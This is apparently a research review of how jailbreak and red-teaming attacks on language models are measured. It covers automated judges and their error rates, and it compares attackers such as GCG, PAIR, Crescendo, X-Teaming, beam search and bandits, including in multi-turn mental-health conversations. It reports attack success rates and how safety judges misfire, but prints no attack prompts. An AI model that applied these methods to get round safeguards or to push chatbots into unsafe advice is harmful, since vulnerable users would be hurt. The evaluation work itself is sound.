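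Two automated judges produced opposite rankings of Llama 2 and Llama 3. The HarmBench classifier gave Llama 2 the higher attack success rate (4.4%, compared with 1.9% for Llama 3), but the difference was no longer significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI Moderation gave Llama 3 the higher rate (7.7%, compared with 3.5% for Llama 2), and that difference remained significant after the correction. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 harmful replies from Llama 3, mostly misinformation. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 safe replies from Llama 3, and 32 of them were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about weapons.

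The cutoff also affected the judge's accuracy. When only a grade of 5 on the 1–5 scale counted as a success, the success rate fell to 1.3%, and the judge must have missed more than two thirds of the harmful replies. Its agreement with the human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), fell from 0.65 to 0.31.

Large differences between attacks showed up with every judge. Wan and colleagues also tried a white-box attack that disables refusal inside the model, and all eight judges gave it a success rate 58 to 91 percentage points higher than GCG's. Judging errors therefore matter most when attacks have similar success rates or when success rates are low. The error rates are approximate because they are based on 48 harmful replies and one person's labels.

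### What each kind of judge gets wrong

Word lists tend to raise false alarms, because any reply without a refusal phrase counts as harmful, even a joke. They also miss harmful replies that contain a listed phrase, and the 37 phrases that Wan and colleagues used include common ones such as "never" and "is not". In early 2024, *HarmBench* found that a word list agreed with human labels on 70% of replies, compared with 88% for a GPT-4 judge and 93% for its own classifier. In Zhang's project, which involved longer conversations, a heuristic judge also labelled too many safe replies as harmful. Simple rules do, however, need almost no computation and always give the same verdict on the same reply.

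Classifiers are fast and consistent too, but their errors depend on which categories they cover. OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation, and 23 of the 35 harmful replies it missed were responses to requests for misinformation. It also classifies the reply without the request, which helps explain why it flagged refusals that named a weapon.

Language-model judges can read the request and apply a written standard, but their verdicts depend on details that shouldn't matter. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tried 12 versions of the instructions to one judge model. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies that the judge called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Averaged over six target models, the range was 13.4 percentage points, and changes in wording alone could produce a range of 10.8 points. The style of a reply can also affect the verdict.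 In *Style Over Substance* (2026), adding a sentence that didn't change a reply's content reversed 8% to 20% of some judges' verdicts, while at least one safety classifier was unaffected.

Replies to attacks are especially hard to judge because they may be encoded, fictional or oddly formatted. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) report in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that their group of language-model judges missed 16.4% of harmful replies and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones, the best balance among the combinations they tried. They chose to favour false alarms over misses, which is sensible when searching for failures but makes counts of those failures less reliable.

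People disagree as well, usually about borderline cases. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people labelled the same 1,050 exchanges. One marked 161 as harmful and the other 103. They agreed on 93%, but random labelling at those frequencies would give 78% agreement, so kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.66. Labellers are also limited by their expertise. Wan and colleagues' labeller could check whether code would work but sometimes couldn't tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false.

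### Remedies and their limits

The simplest protection is a held-out judge, which counts successes but plays no part in the search. HarmBench provides one classifier for developing attacks and another for the final count, and forbids attackers from optimising against the second. On about 600 human-labelled replies, the development classifier made 51 errors and the test classifier 41, with 26 in common. Unrelated errors would have overlapped on only three or four replies, though *HarmBench* concludes that the two classifiers are distinct enough. If false alarms overlap as much as misses do, an attacker that exploited the development classifier's errors might fool the test classifier about half the time.

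The judge that counts successful attacks should therefore be a different kind of judge from the one that guides the search, or people should check its verdicts. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* used GPT-4o instead of the training classifier for the final count, and people confirmed that the automated scores were mostly right.

Another option is to count a success only when several judges agree. If three judges each flag 5% of safe replies independently, all three flag the same safe reply about once in 8,000 cases. But requiring agreement also misses more harmful replies. If each judge catches 80% of them independently, all three catch the same one only 51% of the time. Real judges share many errors, so false alarms fall by less than this calculation suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine language models from seven families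 provided about as much information as two independent voters. Those models were judging whether one sentence follows from another, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that safety judges also share errors, and that on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

Human labels for a sample of replies make it possible to estimate the judge's error rates and correct the result. Solving the earlier formula for the true rate gives

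$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}},$$

which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) calls the Rogan–Gladen estimator. In the earlier example it turns 9.25% back into 5%. The sample must include replies that the judge did not flag, since labels for flagged replies alone say nothing about misses.

The correction depends on accurate estimates of the judge's error rates. If the 5% false positive rate came from 10 errors among 200 safe replies, its 95% confidence interval is about 2.4% to 9%. The corrected success rate could then be anywhere from 0.3% to 7.8%, even if the TPR were known exactly. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore gives a method for calculating a confidence interval for the corrected rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the estimate becomes unstable when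 the judge is weak, because the correction then divides by a number close to zero.

The error rates must also come from replies like those in the test. The MLCommons benchmark measured an unsafe-reply rate of 18.65% under attack, but putting this into the formula with the judges' published error rates gives an impossible true rate of −42%. Those error rates came from 859 labelled replies with a different mix of requests and models, and the judges must have flagged a much smaller share of safe replies in the benchmark than in that set. A search changes the mix again because it selects replies with high scores. For a best-of-$K$ rate or a whole search, testers need to check the episodes that the judge counted as successes and a sample of the others.

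Written criteria reduce disagreements about what the judge should detect. Under HarmBench's rules, for example, a vague reply doesn't count, but harmful content still counts if a warning is attached. Maple and colleagues score separately whether a reply treats harmful behaviour as acceptable and whether it provides practical help, and either can make the reply a violation. When nine people applied these rules to 40 replies, their reliability was 0.88 for the final verdict but only 0.54 and 0.63 for the two component scores. One person labelled the rest of the 859 replies, so the 0.88 figure comes from a small sample.

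In Wan and colleagues' comparison, the yes-or-no GPT-4o judge with stated criteria reached a kappa of 0.81, and the one without them reached 0.76. The prompts differed in other ways too, so the criteria may not explain the whole gain. Judges with clear criteria can still disagree if their criteria differ. HarmBench counts an attempt to write harmful code as a success even if the code has errors. Wan and colleagues' standard is similar for serious requests such as hacking, but for fake news it requires content that could plausibly cause harm. An obvious parody of a news story may therefore succeed under one standard and fail under the other, even if both judges apply their standards correctly.

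## Four attackers compared on mental-health conversations

The Stanford University project compared four attackers (fixed templates, state-aware rules, beam search and a bandit) on conversations in which someone brings a mental-health problem to a chatbot. One student did all the work for a course, and the project is small enough to check by hand. The write-up's footer is dated 2025, but the text cites a preprint from December 2025, so the student must have finished it that month or later.

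### A pilot with 20 opening messages

The target was Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an open-weight model from 2023. Each episode began with a message from a dataset of mental-health conversations, and every attacker had a candidate budget of $N = 4$ and a turn limit of $T = 3$. A rule-based judge scored replies from 0 to 3 by checking for patterns such as overly directive advice or a missing suggestion of professional help. The beam search had a width of 2. The bandit chose among seven families of messages. It used the settings from the seven-family example above, which make its choices nearly random in a short run.

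| Attacker | Mild-concern rate | Episodes | Strict success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 0.50 | 10 of 20 | 0 |
| State-aware rules | 0.30 | 6 of 20 | 0 |
| Beam search | 0.60 | 12 of 20 | 0 |
| Bandit | 0.60 | 12 of 20 | 0 |

No reply scored above 1, so the average maximum severity equals the mild-concern rate and adds no information. The zeros in the last column are weak evidence of safety, because a true rate as high as 14% could still produce 20 clean episodes.

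The student also varied the budget of the template attacker. With one candidate and one turn, it found no mild concerns. Using four candidates in one turn raised the rate of mild concerns to 0.15. Using one candidate over two turns raised it to 0.20, with two replies instead of four. Using four candidates and two turns raised it to 0.55.

With a third turn, the figure then fell to 0.50. An extra turn can't lower the worst score in an episode, so this drop of one episode in 20 must come from random differences between separate runs. Beam search and the bandit beat the templates by two episodes.

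### Testing the ranking

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if two attackers are equally good. That probability is about 0.75 for 12 successes against 10, 0.33 for 10 against 6, and 0.11 for 12 against 6. All three are above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the scores don't establish any ranking.

The test treats the two sets of episodes as independent, but the attackers apparently started from the same 20 messages, which a paired test would take into account. The student gives only totals, so we can calculate the paired result only for the case most favourable to beam search. If beam search succeeded from every message where the rules did and from six more, the p-value would be 0.03, so beam search might be better than the rules. For beam search against the templates, even the most favourable case gives 0.5. A tester would need about 390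 episodes per attacker to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 50% and 60%.

Beam search may also have had more chances for false alarms, with up to 20 target replies per episode instead of 12.

The student suggests that the rules did worst because they made the attacker's purpose obvious. That is plausible, but the rules and templates differed by only four episodes, which may be due to chance.

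### What the judge had flagged

The student labelled 40 replies by hand on the same 0–3 scale. The rule-based judge gave eight of them the same score and the other 32 a higher one. Many of those 32 were good replies in which the chatbot declined to replace a therapist and recommended professional or other trusted support. The judge often marked that recommendation as missing when it was there.

As a second check, the student had a Mistral model rescore 52 replies, all of which the rule-based judge had marked as mild concerns. It confirmed five. The published shares imply these counts for each attacker:

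| Attacker | Replies rescored | Confirmed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| Fixed templates | 8 | 1 | 12.5% |
| Beam search | 17 | 1 | 6% |
| State-aware rules | 11 | 0 | 0% |

Beam search drops from joint first to third. If the same shares applied to whole episodes, the mild-concern rate of 0.60 would fall to about 0.11 for the bandit (roughly two episodes) and 0.04 for beam search (roughly one).

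The bandit's lead in this table, which the student counts in its favour, is very small, at three confirmed replies against one. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.34 for the bandit against beam search and 0.25 for the bandit against the rules.

The second judge agreed with the student's labels on 21 of the 28 replies that both had scored, and it missed some of the concerns the student had found. It also belongs to the same model family as the target, so it may overlook the same problems. The first judge had flagged all 52 of the rescored replies, so the rescoring provides no evidence about harmful replies that the first judge missed.

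In most of the confirmed concerns, the chatbot gave too much detail on a sensitive subject. It usually kept some limits, and none of these replies was severe. All three of the bandit's confirmed replies were of this kind. The same family of messages also had the highest rate under the first judge, at 12 of 14, compared with 1 of 6 for the lowest family.

Those family rates are probably too high. Twenty episodes with four candidates at each of three turns would produce 240 messages, but the published breakdown covers only 64, including 22 opening messages. If it lists only the messages selected at each turn, it leaves out most of the failures. Still, this weakness appeared with both judges, so it is better supported than any comparison between the attackers.

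The original plan was to train an attacker by reinforcement learning, but the student dropped it when early runs showed how unreliable the judge was. An attacker trained on that judge's scores could have earned high rewards by getting the chatbot to recommend a therapist.

### Static and adaptive pressure over 20 turns

The pilot is too small to show whether reacting to replies helps an attacker in this kind of conversation. *The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared a static and an adaptive mode of pressure, using 50 simulated patients, three chatbots from 2025 and conversations of up to 20 turns. In the static mode, the patient followed a plan written in advance. In the adaptive mode, a planner read each reply and chose how the patient would press next. A conversation ended at the first breach of a boundary, such as guaranteeing that nothing would go wrong,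 taking on a professional's role or endorsing a harmful belief.

| Target | Breach rate, static | Breach rate, adaptive | Average turn of breach, static | Average turn of breach, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 98% | 88% | 9.14 | 3.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 88% | 9.77 | 6.25 |
| Grok 3 | 78% | 88% | 8.69 | 4.02 |
| All three | 87.3% | 88% | 9.21 | 4.64 |

Adaptive pressure hardly changed the overall breach rate, but it halved the number of turns needed for a breach. The 95% confidence interval for the change in turns excludes zero for every target. The breach rates were similar because the 20-turn limit was long enough for either mode to succeed in most conversations. With a five-turn limit, the adaptive attacker would probably have had a much higher breach rate.

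Reading the replies only partly explains the adaptive patient's earlier breaches. It was also instructed to reach a breach quickly, whereas the static plans escalate slowly by design. In one published example of a static plan, the first six rounds cover everyday matters. A fairer test would include a fixed plan that applies pressure from the first round.

GPT-5.2 wrote the patient profiles and the breach criteria, played the patients, planned how to pressure the chatbot and judged the replies. Its judgements were used both to guide the adaptive attacker and to count that attacker's successes, which can inflate the success rate. Two of the five authors hold medical degrees, and the researchers checked the conversations of 20 randomly chosen patients by hand.

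### Changing one message and keeping the rest

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) better isolated the effect of the user's behaviour by copying a conversation at a chosen point and continuing each copy with a different kind of user response. For example, a simulated teenager might accept a chatbot's refusal in one copy and push back in another. Because the copies are identical up to that point, later differences in the chatbot's behaviour come from the user's response or from chance.

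The study is also by far the largest of this group. The researchers made 983 versions from 106 scenarios and ran 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbot configurations, including models from late 2026. They ran each version with and without a system prompt that gave the user's age as 13 to 17 and told the chatbot to put safety first. A language model judged each conversation against whichever of 22 safety criteria were relevant.

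Having the teenager push back against the chatbot's limit raised the failure rate on several criteria. The table gives the increase in percentage points, compared with copies of the conversations in which the teenager accepted the limit.

| Type of failure | No added prompt | Teen-aware prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Help with substance misuse | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| Mental-health diagnosis | 11.8 | 9.9 |
| Medication advice | 9.7 | 7.7 |
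| Medical diagnosis | 7.3 | 4.5 |

Without the added prompt, failures on emotional dependence were also 17.6 points more common in conversations with teenagers who declined outside help than with those who accepted it. With the prompt, the difference was 1.6 points. How much the teenager disclosed had less effect on these criteria.

These results suggest that an attacker can gain from choosing its response well, at least against chatbots that set limits. They don't show how much a search would gain, because the simulated teenager followed a trajectory that clinicians had outlined and no program kept the highest-scoring branches.

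Across all the criteria, the chatbots failed 43.3% of the time with no added prompt, with rates ranging from 14.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The teen-aware prompt cut the overall rate to 24.9% and lowered every chatbot's rate, but the chatbots still failed to respond properly 52% of the time in conversations with indirect signs of suicide risk.

These are failures in at least one of about nine versions of a scenario, so the 43.3% is closer to a best-of-$K$ rate than a one-shot rate. In the matched comparisons about offers of help, the average failure rate across all criteria was 19.9% when the teenager accepted and 23.7% when the teenager declined. Those comparisons cover only some of the conversations, but they better indicate how often a single conversation fails.

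### Whether an early bad reply leads to more

Greedy and beam search are both based on the assumption that a harmful reply left in the conversation history makes later ones more likely. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested a similar assumption in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*. Their framework, SIM-VAIL, uses the auditing tool Petri, which was the baseline in Jao and Lampinen's beam-search experiment. A language model plays a vulnerable user who tries to draw out unsafe behaviour over up to ten turns.

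The researchers combined five vulnerabilities, such as depression and psychosis, with six intentions, such as seeking reassurance. They ran each of the 30 resulting profiles three times against each of nine chatbots from 2024 and 2025, producing 810 conversations. A judge scored concerning behaviour from 1 to 10.

The scores rose as conversations went on. The turn-by-turn judge received each exchange separately, so the growing transcript can't have influenced its scores. But the simulated user was trying to cause a failure, and its later messages may have been harder to answer safely.

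To separate these influences, Weilnhammer and colleagues went back to the first reply that scored at least 7 in each of about 500 conversations. In one experiment, they replaced that reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies scored about 0.4 points lower than in a matched continuation from the original reply. In the other experiment, they replaced the user's message just before the concerning reply with a calmer one. The new reply was less concerning, and this effect was much more consistent across conversations (a paired $t$-statistic of 38, compared with 9 for the first effect of the safer reply).

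An early bad reply makes later ones worse by 0.4 points on a ten-point scale, which supports keeping it in the conversation. But this effect is small, and the user's latest message seems to matter more. A search that keeps the worst reply but then sends weak messages could easily be less effective than one that sends better messages.

The chatbots' scores also differed greatly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest. One Claude model played the user and others judged the replies, so the researchers retested Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles. Its score rose to 1.9, still below GPT-5's 3.02 in the main test. In a separate check, models judged their own replies more leniently than other judges did. This may have affected the results of Mock and colleagues, whose judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, was also one of the chatbots they tested.

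### Patients who leave early

Users may leave during a test that runs over several sessions, a problem that short episodes avoid. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) simulated 15 patients with alcohol use disorder over up to four weekly sessions. The patients weren't attackers looking for failures. At every turn, a language model updated ratings of each patient's hopelessness, motivation and other states, then wrote the patient's reply to match.

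The February 2026 study compared four chatbot set-ups with two controls, a self-help booklet and a chatbot instructed to be harmful. The harmful chatbot is the kind of check Kaur recommends, and the framework detected it. All its patients dropped out after one session, and it scored worse on adverse outcomes and on its relationship with the patient.

However, the study recorded fewer self-harm crises with the harmful chatbot than with the therapeutic chatbots, probably because the simulated patients left before they could express one. Only 369 of the 720 planned sessions took place, because patients dropped out or died in the simulation. A count of failures can therefore make a chatbot that drives people away look safer, unless testers also report how long the conversations lasted.

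Adding a detailed therapy prompt to ChatGPT increased the number of adverse outcomes from 217 to 362. Gemini had 262 with the same prompt. The booklet had the most, 489, although it is official patient-education material. This suggests that the totals partly reflect how the simulated patients fare without support, not only harm done by a chatbot.

### What clinicians did and how far they agreed

Twelve clinicians wrote and reviewed SAFE-Teen's scenarios and helped refine its criteria over 11 rounds, and ten later scored 30 conversations without knowing which chatbot had taken part. When a majority of the clinicians agreed on a decision, the judge matched them 91% of the time, but most of those decisions were that a criterion didn't apply. On the 58 decisions where the majority and the judge both rated the reply, their agreement was 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect (Krippendorff's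 alpha). The clinicians' agreement with one another across all decisions was 0.55.

For SIM-VAIL, three psychiatrists among the authors wrote the user profiles and selected the 13 risk measures. Afterwards, 27 doctors gave 488 ratings of single exchanges. Their ratings of concerning behaviour correlated at 0.49 with the judge's, and two doctors' ratings of the same exchange correlated at 0.41. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the judge is at least as reliable as another clinician. That is fair, but it is a low standard when the doctors agreed so little with each other. Of the ten doctors who gave their specialty, none named psychiatry.

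Two language-model judges from different companies agreed far more closely, with a correlation of 0.91 on overall risk. They were scoring whole conversations, which may be easier than scoring single exchanges. They may also share standards that the doctors don't. One of the psychiatrists who designed the study rated 270 whole conversations and agreed with the judge fairly well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.73. Microsoft AI paid for the doctors' ratings and employs one of the lead authors, though the study didn't test Microsoft's assistant.

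Steenstra and colleagues asked six professionals and three graduate students to rate how realistic the simulated patients were. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5. The reviewers found the events between sessions convincing, but some thought the patients' language was too dramatic or too clinical.

Clinicians on the SAFE-Teen project had particular trouble telling partial failures from complete ones, even after two rounds of practice. In the Stanford project, every success had a borderline score of 1, and one student provided all the human labels.

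## Does stronger search win at equal cost?

In the 20-conversation pilot, beam search could get up to 20 replies from the target per episode, while the templates could get only 12. Even a clear win for beam search would not have shown whether it chose better messages or just tried more of them. Giving all attackers the same number of target replies or the same amount of computation avoids this problem.

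The best attacker for a fixed number of chatbot replies may differ from the best one for a fixed amount of computation. Someone testing a closed chatbot usually runs out of replies first, because the provider charges for them or limits them. A developer testing its own model also has to count the computation used by the attacker and the judge.

Stated budgets can mislead too. *Winning by Peeking* (2026), a study of software that selects machine-learning models automatically, gave three systems the same time limit. Two treated it as a hard limit, but the third, the study's own, checked it only before starting another round, so it could run over. Reporting the time each system actually took is enough to reveal this. The study also cites a 2012 result by Bergstra and Bengio, in which random search, when compared at equal budgets, was a stronger baseline than it had seemed.

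Counting attempts is a poor way to compare human attackers with programs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that a program may make orders of magnitude more attempts than a person before its first success and still reach it sooner.

Comparisons of attackers leave out training more often than any other use of resources. He and colleagues gave every multi-turn attacker one attempt of up to five turns and limited PAIR to five queries, so all the attackers used about the same number of target replies in the test. But their own attacker had also used many replies in training. If training takes 5,000 replies and then saves 20 per goal, the attacker must pursue 250 goals to make up for its training. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with about as much computation as it uses for the reinforcement learning of a production model, which makes sense only for an attacker that will run very many tests.

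### The argument for search

The case for stronger search has four premises:

1. Harmful replies cluster in some conversations instead of being spread evenly over all of them.
2. The judge's scores reveal which conversations those are.
3. The attacker can use the scores before its budget runs out.
4. The scores track real harm.

If all four conditions hold, an attacker that follows the scores will find more harmful replies than one that chooses at random at the same cost. If harmful replies were spread evenly, it wouldn't matter which conversation the attacker continued. If the scores were uninformative, late or wrong, the attacker would spend resources on scores that didn't help it choose.

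### Do harmful replies cluster?

The most careful equal-cost study so far comes from Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*. They treat an attack as a way of dividing a fixed amount of computation between optimisation, which improves the prompt, and sampling, which draws more replies to a prompt the attacker already has. With $T$ optimisation steps and $n_t$ replies drawn at step $t$, the attacker must satisfy

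$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(C_t^{\text{opt}} + \sum_{k=1}^{n_t} C_{t,k}^{\text{sample}}\Big) \le B,$$

where the $C$ terms are the costs of each step and each reply, and $B$ is the budget, measured in arithmetic operations.

They ran five attacks, including GCG, BEAST and PAIR, on four open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using 100 HarmBench requests. They saved the prompt from every step and sampled many replies to each, so they could work out afterwards what any division of the budget between steps and replies would have achieved.

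On Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, one optimisation step took as much computation as generating 35 replies for PAIR, 92 for GCG and 392 for the most compute-intensive attack. Yet most published attacks use nearly all their computation on optimisation and sample only one reply at the end. Sampling more replies raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points for the same computation, and could match the original success rate with up to 100 times less.

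Running GCG for 250 steps takes about as much compute as generating 23,000 replies, so drawing 50 replies at the end instead of one adds about 0.2% to the total. Drawing 50 replies raised the success rate from 32% to 65% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 25% to 73% on Gemma 3 1B, so GCG succeeded less often on Gemma than on Llama with one reply but more often with 50.

The study also sent each request unchanged up to 1,000 times. The table compares those results with the results of two of the attacks. Two of the targets have extra defences. "Circuit breakers" disrupt the model's internal computation when it starts to produce harmful content, and "deep alignment" trains the model to go back to refusing after it has begun to comply.

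| Target | Unchanged request, 100 replies | Unchanged request, 1,000 replies | PAIR, then 50 replies | GCG, then 50 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 32% | 45% | 44% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 61% | 36% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 4% | 9% | 5% | 12% |
| Llama 2 7B, deep alignment | 4% | 9% | 12% | 37% |

Whether PAIR beats plain resampling depends on whether the two are matched by target replies or by computation. PAIR ran for up to 20 steps before its 50 final replies, for a total of about 70 target replies. It did better on three of the four models than the nearest baseline by that count, which was sending the unchanged request 100 times. But PAIR also has to run an attacker model, so it used as much computation as about 750 target replies. Compared with sending the unchanged request 1,000 times, PAIR was not clearly ahead on any model and was far behind on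 Llama 3.1 8B. The attacker model was Vicuna 13B, from 2023, and a better one might have done more with the same number of steps.

Resampling also provides good evidence that failures cluster in some of the requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate was 12% with one reply, 31% with ten, 44% with 100 and 61% with 1,000. If every request had the same 12% chance per reply, ten replies would have succeeded on 72% of requests and 100 on practically all.

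But that kind of clustering helps a search only if the attacker can choose which requests to try. Most tests give every request its own budget, so the attacker can't move tries from a hard request to an easy one. In those tests, search helps only if some messages or conversations about the same request work much better than others. Some do work much better, as Hughes and colleagues found when their successful prompts worked again about 30% of the time, far more often than new prompts did.

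A tester who is free to choose subjects can gain even more. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco combined tree search with one-shot persuasion and found success rates of 5.8% on Opus 4.8 and 8.2% on Fable 5.1. The highest subcategory rates were 26.7% for phishing and ransomware on Opus 4.8 and 45.6% for psychological manipulation on Fable 5.1. The weak spots hardly overlapped, so an attacker that had learned where Opus 4.8 is weak would have to start again on its successors. For example, requests for help with exploit development succeeded 21.9% of the time on Opus 4.8 and never on either Fable model.

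### Do scores show where they are?

Beyer and colleagues found that the scores of replies fall into roughly three groups. On their judge's scale from 0 to 1, refusals score below 0.1, compliant but incomplete or irrelevant answers score between 0.3 and 0.5, and harmful answers score above 0.5. Among refusals, the score barely distinguishes attempts that nearly worked from hopeless ones, so a search guided only by scores gets little useful information when a chatbot refuses nearly everything.

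Optimisation mostly didn't turn partial answers, the middle group, into harmful ones. As GCG ran, the target refused less often, but the share of its non-refusals that were harmful stayed almost constant on three of the four models. The researchers expected this to result from GCG's proxy goal, which rewards a compliant opening but not harmful content after it. But they have no explanation for why a version of GCG rewarded for harmfulness itself showed the same pattern, even when the same judge guided the attack and counted the results.

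So optimisation can raise the success rate by making harmful replies more common, without making the worst replies any worse. For example, if 20% of non-refusals are harmful, raising non-refusals from 10% to 50% of all replies raises harmful replies from 2% to 10%.

The bigger problem is that several attacks barely improved their prompts. Beyer and colleagues drew 50 replies to the prompt from each step and compared the results with those for the first prompt. Only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR improved consistently. The other attacks owed much of their success to good starting templates or to the number of replies. Jao and Lampinen's beam search fits the same pattern, since choosing survivors at random produced most of its gain over a single conversation.

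An OpenAI experiment that kept the number of queries equal provides evidence against this. An untrained attacker model tried to make a GPT-5-series model break its developer's instructions. In one version its attempts were independent, and in the other it saw the result of each attempt before writing the next. The sequential version succeeded more often, and its lead grew as the number of queries increased.

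The attacker in that experiment could learn from more than a score, because OpenAI's tool can return the target's whole response, the probabilities of its words, and comments from judge models. Novikova and colleagues likewise found that the reasons for a failure helped much more than its score. The evidence is therefore better for using feedback than for ranking by severity, which is all that greedy selection and a simple beam search do.

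### Can the attacker use them in time?

*MT-JailBench*, published in May 2026, tested how much conversational attackers depend on their budgets. It rebuilt five published attacks from interchangeable parts and ran them on the same 159 HarmBench behaviours. Each attack first ran with its original settings and up to 50 interactions with the target. Then all five were allowed at most ten interactions and three retries per turn, with no restarts. The researchers counted successes both by each attack's own judge and by requiring three judges to agree. The table gives the success rates on GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

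| Attack | Own settings, own judge | 10 interactions, own judge | Own settings, three judges | 10 interactions, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

ActorBreaker's success rate fell by more than half when it was limited to ten interactions. It switches to a new plan when one fails, and ten interactions allow few switches. X-Teaming, which restarts with new strategies, also succeeded less often. Crescendo, which has one fixed strategy, seemed to gain five points, but a difference of that size between two runs of 159 behaviours could easily be chance.

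Crescendo moved from fourth place to first with the smaller budget and the stricter count. The table below compares Crescendo with X-Teaming, the most elaborate of the five methods, on all four targets. Each figure is X-Teaming's lead in percentage points when three judges had to agree.

| Target | Own settings, up to 50 interactions | 10 interactions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +7.8 | −7.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | +14.5 | −4.4 |
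| Llama 3 8B | +6.7 | −6.9 |
| GPT-5 | +18.7 | +6.9 |

X-Teaming won on all four targets when attacks were allowed up to 50 interactions, but lost on three of them under the smaller limit. The attacks in the 50-interaction comparison didn't all use the same number of interactions, because their original settings determined how much of the limit they used. Some of X-Teaming's lead may come from its extra runs.

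Another experiment supports that explanation. Both attacks used the same rules for retrying and stopping, and each ran repeatedly. X-Teaming took a different strategy from a prepared list for each run. Crescendo kept its single strategy, so its runs differed only through random variation in the attacker model's writing. Crescendo reached a high success rate within the first few runs, while X-Teaming's rate climbed more slowly, and the two ended at about the same level.

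Random variation within one strong strategy can work as well as a list of different strategies, because a new strategy is useful only if it leads to good messages. Suppose each run of the strong strategy succeeds 40% of the time, independently of the others. Three runs then have a 78% chance of at least one success. If the strategies on the list succeed only 20% of the time on average, it takes about seven runs to reach the same chance. The list has the advantage when the strong strategy keeps failing on the same requests and other strategies succeed on them.

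*MT-JailBench* also replaced Crescendo's parts one at a time with parts from the other attacks. Replacing the message-writer had the largest effect, and every substitute lowered the success rate substantially. Replacing the rules for rewording a failed message and for deciding when to retry or restart had a moderate effect. Crescendo and X-Teaming had the best message-writers, and they are the only two of the five attacks that write each message after reading the previous reply. This is consistent with feedback helping, but other differences between these two attacks and the other three may explain the result.

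Tree search may have even less time to learn. In Franco's study, 247 of 477 successes against Fable 5 and 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1 came at the first step of the search, before the attacker had any reply to learn from. Each later step added fewer successes than the one before.

### Where learning beat random choice

Learning has clearly beaten random choice in some comparisons with equal numbers of trials. The strongest case is Zymet and colleagues' bandit, which succeeded up to five times as often as random combination over 10,000 attempts. The conditions suited the bandit because its options differed greatly in how well they worked, lessons from one request applied to others, and it had thousands of attempts to use those lessons.

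How much it helps to reuse successful templates depends on the number of attempts. In the earlier example, two of the 100 bookshop templates produce a spoiler half the time. With 50 attempts, a tester who chooses templates at random has about a 39% chance of finding a spoiler. A tester who plans to reuse whatever works has the same chance, because there is nothing to reuse before the first success. With 1,000 attempts, the random tester finds about ten spoilers. The tester who reuses templates needs about 100 attempts to find the first spoiler and then succeeds half the time, for a total of about 450.

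A learner's advantage can disappear again at very large budgets. In ASTRA's simulation, the more sophisticated of two learning rules led with a few hundred conversations, but the simpler one eventually caught up. Random choice can catch up too if success is measured as the share of goals met at least once, since enough random tries will meet every achievable goal.

These cases are consistent with the results of Beyer and colleagues, whose attacks started afresh on every request and kept nothing they had learned from earlier ones. A bandit or trained attacker spreads the effort of learning over the whole test. This is a good reason to prefer learning across episodes to a deeper search within each one, at least when the tester has many goals and a limited budget for each.

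### Do the scores track harm?

*MT-JailBench* shows that the answer depends heavily on how replies are judged. On GPT-4o, requiring three judges to agree cut Foot-in-the-Door's success rate from 86.8% to 17.6% and Chain of Attack's from 92.5% to 49.1%. Both attacks use yes-or-no judges that turned out to be lenient. Crescendo and X-Teaming, whose judge grades replies on a five-point scale, lost only 9 and 15 percentage points.

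The drop for Foot-in-the-Door probably overstates its weakness. An attack that uses a lenient judge stops as soon as that judge scores a reply as a success, so it doesn't go on to look for a reply that would pass a stricter judge. Foot-in-the-Door might have continued and succeeded if a stricter judge had guided it. But it would also have used more of its budget, so the result still undermines its original lead.

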